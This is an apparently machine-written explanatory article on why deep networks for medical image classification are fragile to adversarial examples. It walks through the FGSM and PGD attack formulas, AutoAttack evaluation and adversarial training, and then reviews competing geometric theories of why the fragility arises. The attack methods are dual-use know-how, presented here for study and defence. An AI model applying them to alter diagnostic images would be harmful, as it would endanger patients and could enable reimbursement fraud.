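# Why deep networks for medical classification are fragile, and what theory has yet to explain

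## What it means for a medical classifier to be fragile

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training on examples. In medicine, such networks often serve as classifiers that assign a skin photograph, retinal scan or heart tracing to one of several diagnostic classes. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that these networks perform at expert level on several such tasks, but that an imperceptible change to the image can easily change the diagnosis. A classifier is fragile when its answer changes although nothing medically relevant in the input has changed. A classifier can be fragile even if its test accuracy is high, and researchers still disagree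 about why.

### From pixels to a diagnosis

Take a network that must label a chest X-ray either "pneumothorax" or "no finding". A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and its main sign on the image may be a faint line where the edge of the lung has pulled away. Suppose the image has 224 by 224 pixels, each with a grey value between 0 (black) and 1 (white). For the network it is then a list $x$ of 50,176 numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces two scores, $z_1$ for pneumothorax and $z_0$ for no finding, and a formula called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

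$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}}$$

The answer is the class with the higher score. Images on which the two scores are equal form the decision boundary.

Training begins with random weights $\theta$. For each X-ray $x$ with correct class $y$, a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ measures the network's error. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls toward 0. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The same calculus also gives $\nabla_x L$, the response of the loss to a small change in each pixel. Most attacks keep the weights fixed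 and change the image to raise the loss.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and it is misleading when a disease is rare. If 50 of 1,000 test X-rays show a pneumothorax, a program that always answers "no finding" is 95% accurate but misses every patient who needs treatment. Balanced accuracy averages the share correct within each class, so the same program scores 50%, the same as chance. A third measure, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no cut-off between the classes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a pneumothorax gets a higher pneumothorax score than a randomly chosen image without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. When computed on ordinary test data, all three measure how well the network performs on the collected images, but not how well it would perform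 if their pixel values changed by a few grey levels.

### The 2013 discovery and the definition that followed

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to search for very small changes that would make a network misclassify an image. They found such changes routinely and called the altered images adversarial examples. Images built to fool one network often fooled another with a different design, or one trained on a separate, non-overlapping set of data. Random noise of similar size produced error rates of only 2 to 3%, against 100% for the adversarial images on the network they targeted. The team guessed that adversarial images sit in "pockets" that lie close to nearly every ordinary image but are so improbable that a test set almost never includes an image from one.

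Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the definition now in general use. Let $x$ be an image that the network correctly assigns to class $c$, and let $g_k$ be its score for class $k$. An adversarial example is a valid image $z$ for which

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z)\le\varepsilon .$$

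The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and $d$ is usually one of two norms of the change $\delta = z - x$. The maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i|\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any pixel. The L2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the straight-line distance between $x$ and $z$.

The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. Shifting every pixel of a 224 × 224 chest X-ray by one grey level out of 255 produces a change with an L2 norm of 224/255, or about 0.88. Changing one pixel by 224 grey levels, from black to almost white, produces the same L2 norm. In the maximum norm, the first change measures 1/255 and the second 224/255. Work on image classifiers tends to use the maximum norm, partly for a reason Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*: an 8-bit image discards all detail finer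 than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that.

Both norms are substitutes for checking that the correct diagnosis has not changed, which only a clinician can judge. Few people would doubt that a photograph of a lorry still shows a lorry after changes of a few grey levels. The judgement is harder for a pneumothorax visible only as a faint line, and Dong and colleagues point out that the diagnostically important regions of medical images usually occupy few pixels. A change that erased the line would remove the evidence of disease, so a different prediction from the network would be correct.

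### Estimating robust accuracy

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no change within the budget produces a wrong answer. Nobody can check every possible change, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might cause more errors, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

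The simplest gradient-based attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues. It takes one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Every pixel moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea in smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

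$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings any pixel changed by more than the budget back within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

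PGD can still fail badly, making a network look safer than it is. If a network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant has this effect without changing the network's answers. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, one using the cross-entropy and the other a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth tries random square patches without using gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published defences. The drop exceeded 10 percentage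 points for 13 of them, including a defence for handwritten digits that fell from 64.25% to zero.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation, usually done with PGD, searches for the change to each training image that most increases the loss. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Dong and colleagues set out the same objective for diagnostic networks.

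Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark. The rows below are from its April 2026 leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
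| Top-ranked entry, with 300 million extra synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Even these scores are upper bounds. Another entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but 73.10% once evaluators adapted the attack to its design. The methods also do not carry over to hospitals unchanged. Dong and colleagues warn that medical tasks differ from tasks with photographs in their amount of data, features and form.

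### Attack, degradation and shift

One reason a network may misread a chest X-ray is that someone altered the file on purpose. Dong and colleagues consider money the strongest motive, since an altered image could influence an automated reimbursement decision. An attacker with full knowledge of the network can compute gradients directly (a white-box attack). An attacker who can only submit images and read the outputs must search by trial and error (a black-box attack). Without even that access, an attacker has to build the image on another network and hope it also fools the target.

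The image may also be poor because the patient moved, the exposure was too low, or software compressed the file too heavily. *RobustBench* treats common corruptions like these as a separate category from adversarial changes, although a classifier's answer should not change under either. Under distribution shift, the image is good but comes from a different source than the training data, such as a hospital with other scanners and other patients. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* also separates input alterations, external data and adversarial attacks, three of the eight concepts it lists.

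These failures require different measurements. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case within a small region around one image. Resistance to degradation is normally an average over the blur or noise that equipment produces. Distribution shift compares performance on two populations of images. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* also distinguishes average-case from worst-case robustness. A network with 0% robust accuracy could work acceptably for years on a ward where nobody tampers with files, because chance almost never produces the worst case, while one that withstands every change of 8/255 could still fail at another hospital, where the images may be much further apart in pixel terms.

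### What a theory has to explain

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists six phenomena that an explanation of adversarial examples should cover, and notes that no explanation is widely accepted. Four of these phenomena, together with the weak effect of random noise, make up the core of the problem.

- Adversarial examples occur in nearly all networks that come out of standard training. Salvatore and colleagues note that they also affect CLIP, a model that learned by matching images to text instead of to fixed class labels. Simple linear classifiers have them too, so depth alone cannot be the reason.
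- They transfer. An image built against one network often fools another with a different architecture or different training data, which rules out an explanation based purely on the accidents of a single training run.
- Random noise of the same size rarely does harm. Wrong answers must therefore take up a very small share of the directions around an image, even though some of them are close by. Noise is also a poor vaccine. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, against 89.4% with no such training and 17.9% with adversarial training.
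- The changes look like noise. Amplified until they are visible, they generally show no recognisable trace of the class that the network now reports.
- Adversarial training is costly and usually lowers clean accuracy. With ten PGD steps per image, each update of the weights takes roughly eleven times the computation. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity.

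The loss of clean accuracy is easy to underestimate because papers seldom report the accuracy of the same network without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made this comparison for 186 robust models. For the 90 with a published baseline of exactly the same architecture, the mean loss ranged from 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget to 14.0 points on the hundred-class CIFAR-100. The mean loss on ImageNet was 8.5 points, but the true gap is probably wider because the baselines came from an older training recipe. Adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy, but there are exceptions. One ImageNet model slightly exceeded its baseline, and in the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the clean error from 0.94% to 0.84%.

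The other two phenomena on Gorton and Lewis's list are stranger. People find the internal units of adversarially trained networks easier to interpret. A network trained only on adversarial images with the wrong labels can classify ordinary images correctly.

### Can, must, or does

Theories of fragility often seem to contradict one another when they address different questions. Some show that fragility can occur. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), for example, is about networks whose weights are random rather than trained. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that linear behaviour in high dimensions is "sufficient" to cause adversarial examples. Their argument established a possible mechanism, but not whether it causes most of the fragility in a given trained network.

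Researchers have also tried to prove that every classifier that meets certain conditions must be fragile. The conditions are essential because the changes that fool networks do not usually fool people, which makes human vision a counterexample to any broader claim. Goodfellow and colleagues added that a sufficiently large network can represent a function that resists small changes, though training is not guaranteed to find it. A theorem of this kind must therefore specify what prevents robustness, whether it is the geometry of the data, the number of training images, the size of the network or the training method.

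The best evidence for a causal claim about trained networks is an intervention. Gorton and Lewis varied how many features a toy network packs into a layer of fixed size, and its vulnerability rose and fell with that number. They could not adjust the packing directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they compared versions with different amounts of adversarial training and measured the packing by proxy. This tests the effect of adversarial training on packing, when the claim is that packing causes vulnerability. Salvatore and colleagues report a correlation across 18 networks between robust accuracy and a geometric property of each network's classes. Their theory predicted the correlation, which supports the theory, but networks that differ in robustness usually also differ in size and training data, and those differences could explain the correlation.

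To test whether a suspected factor causes the pneumothorax network's fragility, one would train two versions that differ only in that factor and compare their robust accuracy at similar clean accuracy. The success of adversarial training does not replace this test, because adversarial training changes the features, the decision boundary and the internal representation all at once. The size of the effect also matters, because a factor could be a cause of fragility and still account for only a few of the almost 95 percentage points between a standard network's clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

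## How many tiny pixel changes add up to a wrong diagnosis

Changing one pixel of a chest X-ray by one grey level has almost no effect on a classifier. But a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and an attacker can choose whether to make each one slightly lighter or darker. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the combined effect of these changes is the main cause of adversarial examples, because deep networks behave too much like a simple weighted sum. Other researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

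### The linear argument

Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and answers "pneumothorax" if the total $s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$ is above zero. A change $\delta$ to the image moves the score by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the most damaging upward change raises every pixel with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$:

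$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\sum_i w_i\delta_i=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i| .$$

With $n$ pixels and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only $\varepsilon$.

Suppose each of the 50,176 weights is either $+1/224$ or $-1/224$. Their absolute values sum to 224, so at $\varepsilon = 1/255$ the worst change moves the score by 224/255, or about 0.88. If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by one grey level, most of the contributions cancel. The average effect is then zero, with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = 1/255$, or about 0.004. Both changes alter every pixel by one grey level, so they are the same size in the maximum norm and in the L2 norm. Yet the worst change moves the score by 224 times the standard deviation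 of the random one, a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels.

A shift of 0.88 is large for this classifier. Its scores are typically about 0.5 in size if the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image and the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5. If the score is the gap between the two class scores in the softmax, an X-ray with a score of 0.5 gets a 62% probability of pneumothorax. The worst change lowers the score to −0.38 and the probability to 41%, so the answer becomes "no finding". For coin-toss noise to do the same, its effect on the score would have to be more than 127 standard deviations from its average. The probability of that is below 1 in $10^{3500}$, so testing the classifier with random noise would almost certainly never reveal the failure.

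Very close to a given image, a deep network's score behaves like a weighted sum whose weights are the gradient $\nabla_x s$. The worst change moves the score by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x s\|_1$, where the subscript 1 means the sum of absolute values, and noise with random signs moves it by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x s\|_2$. The ratio between them depends on how many pixels influence the score. If only 400 pixels along the edge of the lung mattered, all equally, the worst change would have 20 times the effect of noise instead of 224 times.

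Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these networks are easier to train. When the team moved a digit image steadily along one gradient-sign direction, the class scores rose and fell in straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes. Linearity could also explain transfer, because networks that learn the same task may end up with similar effective weights, so that a change that fools one also fools another. To test this, the team built adversarial images against a deep network and tested two simpler classifiers on them. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and a classifier that responds only near stored reference points. Similar weights therefore seem to explain much of the transfer,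 though the team accepted that they do not explain all of it.

### What the linear argument leaves out

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that extra pixels increase the original score as well as the change to it, so their ratio stays the same. They enlarged images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added slight noise and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a change with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having about 50 times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

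They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each 100 × 100 image has random noise in its left half, and its right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images per class ignored the left half and separated the classes perfectly. The smallest change that moves an image to the decision boundary turns its right half mid-grey, and a person would also place that image between the two classes.

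These results fit the arithmetic of the linear argument but narrow its conclusion. Suppose each pixel contributes evidence of average strength $\mu$ towards the correct class, so that the score is $\mu\sum_i|w_i|$. The worst change removes $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so it changes the answer whenever $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\mu$, whatever the number of pixels. In the black-and-white task $\mu$ is 0.5, or about 128 grey levels. In the X-ray example it is 0.5/224, just over half a grey level. A linear classifier is fragile when it adds up very weak evidence from very many pixels, and linearity alone does not determine whether it does this.

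Tanay and Griffin's last objection is that the changes that fool a linear classifier don't look like those that fool deep networks. The linear digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues failed on 99% of images when each pixel could change by up to 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, which is easily visible. Tanay and Griffin thought the change looked roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, although Goodfellow's team had found it unrecognisable. The changes that fool deep networks on photographs are far smaller and look like fine-grained noise. A deep network's decision boundary must therefore lie much closer to the images than a good linear classifier's does, and the rival accounts disagree about why.

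### Rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues compared their "pockets" of adversarial images to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every number even though a randomly drawn number is almost never rational. Tanay and Griffin built a classifier based on this comparison. It labels positive irrationals and negative rationals "plus" and all other numbers "minus". It separates randomly drawn positive and negative numbers perfectly, yet there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number.

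This picture explains why a classifier can be accurate and resistant to noise, yet still fragile. In Szegedy's digit experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but about half of the answers were still correct. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size made every answer wrong.

The main weakness of the idea, as Tanay and Griffin noted, is that nobody has explained why training would produce such a strange rule. The comparison to the rational numbers also cannot be literally true. A network's scores vary continuously with the pixels, so if a wrong class scores highest on one image, it also scores highest on every image within some small distance. Adversarial regions therefore have volume, unlike the rational numbers. The long stretches of wrong answers that Goodfellow and colleagues traced are further evidence against the comparison. Transfer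 is also hard to explain, because separately trained networks would need pockets in the same places.

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2022) trained the same small digit network ten times from different random starting weights. They collected adversarial versions of one image of a 1, then sampled 1,000 new images from the range of pixel values those versions covered. Images from one such region fooled the target network 91.5% of the time but never fooled the other nine. Images from another region fooled all ten, at rates from 48% to 97%. The researchers concluded that the classification boundary is highly fractured and conjectured that these regions have zero probability. That may be true among images a camera would produce, but the regions are lower-dimensional partly because the method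 holds many pixels fixed. The experiment is better evidence that adversarial images transfer unevenly between networks than that they are isolated points.

### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's explanation starts from the fact that real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let $u$ measure the lung-edge sign of a pneumothorax, and let $v$ measure a faint texture that is almost exactly zero in every X-ray the hospital has collected. One classifier uses the score $u$, and another uses $u + 10v$. They agree on practically every X-ray, so you can't distinguish them with ordinary tests. But an X-ray with $u = 1$ and $v = 0$ is a distance of 1 from the first boundary and only $1/\sqrt{101}$, about 0.1, from the second, because the second boundary is tilted towards the data along a direction in which the data hardly vary.

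For linear classifiers they worked out how much tilting costs. Let the data be normally distributed, with variance $v_z$ along the tilting direction and $v_\perp$ across it. Tilting the boundary from angle $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the answer for a share of images equal to

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\Big(\sqrt{v_z/v_\perp}\,\tan\theta_2\Big)-\arctan\!\Big(\sqrt{v_z/v_\perp}\,\tan\theta_1\Big)\right].$$

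If $v_z$ is a millionth of $v_\perp$, increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the answers but brings the boundary about six times closer to typical images. Random noise seldom reveals the problem because it rarely points along the shortest path to the boundary.

The proof shows that a fragile boundary can be as accurate as a safe one, but not that training produces the fragile one. Tanay and Griffin attributed the strongest tilts to overfitting and reported that enough regularisation, a penalty on large weights, avoids them in linear classifiers. Other experiments suggest that this remedy is limited. When Szegedy and colleagues raised the penalty on a linear digit classifier ten-thousandfold, the average change needed to fool it on every training image rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but its test error rose from 7.4% to 20%. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a related penalty on the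 first layer of a deep network. Even a small penalty left the network with more than 5% error on its training images, and smaller penalties brought no benefit.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks by conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt. The gradient would then point along directions in which real images differ, which would explain why the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people.

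### Dimples around the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a mechanism by which training brings the boundary close to the data. They observe that natural images lie on or near a smooth surface, or manifold, with 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. For a 224 × 224 X-ray, this would leave more than 45,000 directions that lead off the surface. No training image lies out there, so nothing penalises the network for what it does there.

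In Shamir and colleagues' account, the boundary starts in a random position. Wherever it passes above or below a region of the surface that contains images of both classes, one class is on the wrong side, and training pulls the boundary towards the surface. After this fast "clinging" phase, the boundary runs close to the whole surface. A slower "dimpling" phase then bends it just under the images of one class and just over those of the other. Shallow dimples are enough because the network develops steep gradients perpendicular to the surface. The researchers observed both phases in a two-layer network trained on points along a line in a plane, and again with points in a plane within three-dimensional space.

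The model explains several facts about adversarial examples. An attack needs to move an image only a tiny distance off the surface to cross the boundary. The change looks like noise because a typical direction perpendicular to the surface spreads over all the pixels, with entries of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and is unrelated to how the other class looks. Adversarial training has to push the dimples deeper, which takes longer, forces sharper bends between neighbouring images, and reduces clean accuracy somewhat. Once the dimples are deep enough, the shortest route across the boundary runs partly along the surface, so attacks on robust networks begin to resemble the target class.

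The dimple picture explains transfer less well. In three dimensions, only one direction is perpendicular to the surface, so a boundary can approach it only from above or below. With more than 45,000 directions, two networks that start from different random weights could develop their steep gradients along different ones, and a change built for one network would then do little to the other. For changes to transfer, the data must somehow favour particular directions, and it is unclear from the dimple picture which ones. The surface is also harder to identify in real images. It is known exactly for a synthetic line or plane, but for real images Shamir and colleagues have to approximate it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs an image. Whether a faint line on an X-ray counts as on or off the surface could then depend on how well the autoencoder reproduces faint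 lines.

### Networks with random weights

Mathematicians can prove more about untrained networks, because their weights follow a known distribution. The simplest case is a single weighted sum with random weights. An input $x$ of $d$ numbers then typically lies about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$ from the decision boundary. For the X-ray in the earlier example, this distance is 112/224, or 0.5, which corresponds to an average change of about half a grey level per pixel. Several theorems show that random deep networks have adversarial examples at roughly the same distance.

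*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) traces the series to Daniely and Shacham, who proved the result in 2020 for fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The 2020 proof required a fixed number of layers, each narrower than the last. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri replaced the narrowing condition with a much milder one in 2021, and Montanari and Wu removed all conditions on width in 2023.

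Image classifiers are more often convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Daniely proved in 2025 that random convolutional networks also have adversarial examples, but the proof placed them farther from the input than necessary and gave no efficient way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel reduced the distance to the order of $\|x\|_2/\sqrt{d}$ and showed that a single gradient step reaches such an example with probability at least 0.95.

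Let $F(x)$ be the output of the random network, whose sign gives the predicted class. The proof has three steps, each of which holds with high probability.

1. The output is bounded: $|F(x)|\le a$ for some constant $a$. The scaling of the random weights prevents the signal from growing much from layer to layer.
2. The gradient is large: $\|\nabla F(x)\|_2\ge C$ for some constant $C$. Each layer shrinks a signal by at most a constant factor, and there are only a fixed number of layers.
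3. The gradient barely changes nearby. At every point within a distance $2a/C$ of $x$, it differs from $\nabla F(x)$ by at most $C/3$. The gradient spreads so thinly over the positions of a large image that small shifts in the units' responses hardly affect it.

The last two steps guarantee a gradient of at least $2C/3$ throughout that neighbourhood. Following it downhill for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore lowers the output by at least

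$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}.$$

Since the output was at most $a$, it must have changed sign. The formal proof replaces the continuous path with one step of the same length. The hardest part is bounding how much a random convolutional layer can stretch its input. Daniely and Mehalel do this by splitting the input into frequencies that the layer processes separately.

The theorem assumes that the network has constant depth and that width does not grow too much from one layer to the next. The number of channels must also be at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of image positions. The nonlinear step must be smooth, which excludes the common rule that replaces negative values with zero, although Daniely and Mehalel expect similar ideas to work there. The result describes how the distance scales as images grow, but it gives no usable figure for a particular scanner.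 With the constants written in the proof, even a single convolutional layer and the most favourable nonlinear step give a guaranteed distance of about 14,700, whereas two greyscale images of 224 × 224 pixels can be at most 224 apart.

A more basic limit is that the theorems apply to random networks, which nobody uses to diagnose patients. A random network's answers are arbitrary, so changing one does not turn a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. Training also makes the weights depend on the images, while all three steps require weights drawn independently of the input. A trained network could produce much larger outputs on real X-rays, in which case the first step would fail, or outputs that barely change near them, in which case the second would fail. The theorems show that networks are normally fragile before training, but not whether training removes that fragility, preserves it or replaces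 it with another kind.

### Accurate classifiers that withstand noise

A theory of diagnostic networks has to cover accurate classifiers. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is about networks that classify well and tolerate heavy random noise but still have adversarial examples close by. For the 2024 journal version, the team tested networks on photographs, clothing and traffic signs. They measured the smallest change along the gradient direction that fooled the network, then tried 2,000 random changes up to 5 or 10 times as long in the L2 norm. An image counted as vulnerable to noise if any of the 2,000 changed the network's answer.

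| Test images | Numbers per image | Clean accuracy | Fooled by the attack | Of these, fooled by noise 5 times as long | Of these, fooled by noise 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 784 | 99.4% | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 2,700 | 98.5% | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Large photographs (ImageNet, ResNet50) | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | not tested | 2.5% |

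The first three rows are medians over two-class tasks, while the last is a network with 1,000 classes, so the comparison between rows is only rough. Still, noise was least effective on the largest images, as the theory predicts. If the boundary is flat near an image and lies at distance $r$, the probability that a random change of length up to $R$ crosses it is at most

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

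For an X-ray with 50,176 pixels and noise 10 times as long as the attack, this is about 1 in $10^{110}$.

Real boundaries do not follow the formula closely. Under the formula, each random change of that length has about a 1 in 10 million chance of fooling the network on a small photograph, so 2,000 tries should fool it on about one image in 5,000. In the experiment, 2,000 tries fooled it on two images in five. Either the boundary curves around the images or it lies closer than the attack found, which is possible because the attack searched in only one direction. Noise detects adversarial weakness poorly, but on small images it does so much better than the flat model implies.

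Sutton and colleagues also built a model in which accuracy and fragility arise together. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the two centres are only 0.1 apart, so the balls overlap. But in high dimensions, a flat boundary halfway between the centres still classifies nearly every point correctly, because almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, an effect called concentration of measure. With points spread evenly through the balls in 50,176 dimensions, their bounds put the error rate below 1 in $10^{27}$. Yet an attack of length 0.1 can cause an error on almost every point, while a random change of that length does so with a probability below 1 in $10^{22}$. The same attack tends to work on other points of the same class, just as the sign pattern in the linear example works on every X-ray.

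This result depends on the small gap between typical points and the boundary. When Sutton and colleagues changed the model to two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, random changes caused errors at a rate that did not approach zero as the dimension grew. A modest margin protects a classifier from ordinary noise, so testing with noise does not reveal its adversarial examples. On the small photographs, adding noise during training had little effect on the share of images open to attack, and large amounts of noise reduced accuracy.

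## Limits set by dimension, sample size and model size

A pneumothorax classifier with a 1% error rate misclassifies a region of the space of possible X-rays. Under certain conditions, mathematicians can prove that any region of that size lies close to almost every X-ray, whatever the region's shape and however the classifier works. If real images met those conditions, the only way to make the classifier robust would be to make it far more accurate. Other proofs show that robustness can also be limited by the number of training images or weights.

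### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to decide which sphere the point is on. After training on 50 million points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new ones. The team then attacked it with a version of PGD that moves a point along its own sphere, so that the correct answer never changes. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

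The cause is the concentration of measure that also appears in Sutton and colleagues' model. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, a random point's height above or below the equator is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.045 for 500 dimensions, whichever direction counts as the pole. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single round cap at one pole. But even a cap that covers just 1% of the surface reaches down to 0.10 above the equator, where most points are. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is therefore at most about

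$$d(E)\approx\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share $\mu$ of a normal distribution in the upper tail. With 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of 1 in 10 million. Even an error rate of $10^{-20}$ would raise it only to 0.41. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 more networks, with three architectures and different amounts of data, and found that all of them came close to this limit.

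High dimension causes fragility here only when the network makes some errors. The team also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i\alpha_i z_i^2=1$, where the $z_i$ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. This network makes no errors if all 500 values $\alpha_i$ lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited data, training found such values, and the network had no adversarial examples. With a million examples, 325 of the values fell outside the range. Their effects cancelled on almost every input, so the estimated error rate was only about $10^{-20}$, but an attacker can move a point in a direction where they do not cancel.

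### From spheres to images

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any concentrated distribution, meaning one in which almost every point lies close to any set that holds at least half the probability. Suppose "close" means within a distance $b$, "almost every" means more than 99%, and the errors hold 1% of the probability.

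1. If the points within $b$ of an error held less than half the probability, the remaining points would hold more than half. More than 99% of all points would then lie within $b$ of those remaining points, including at least one error. But the remaining points are all farther than $b$ from every error, which is a contradiction.
2. The points within $b$ of an error therefore hold at least half the probability. Applying concentration to that set puts more than 99% of all points within $2b$ of an error.

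When the $n$ parts of an input vary independently, $b$ is on the order of $\sqrt n$ changed parts. If X-rays consisted of 50,176 black or white pixels, each set by a coin toss, then for any classifier with a 1% error rate, flipping about 260 pixels (0.5% of the image) would be enough to turn at least half of all images into errors. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes the same result for binary inputs in general.

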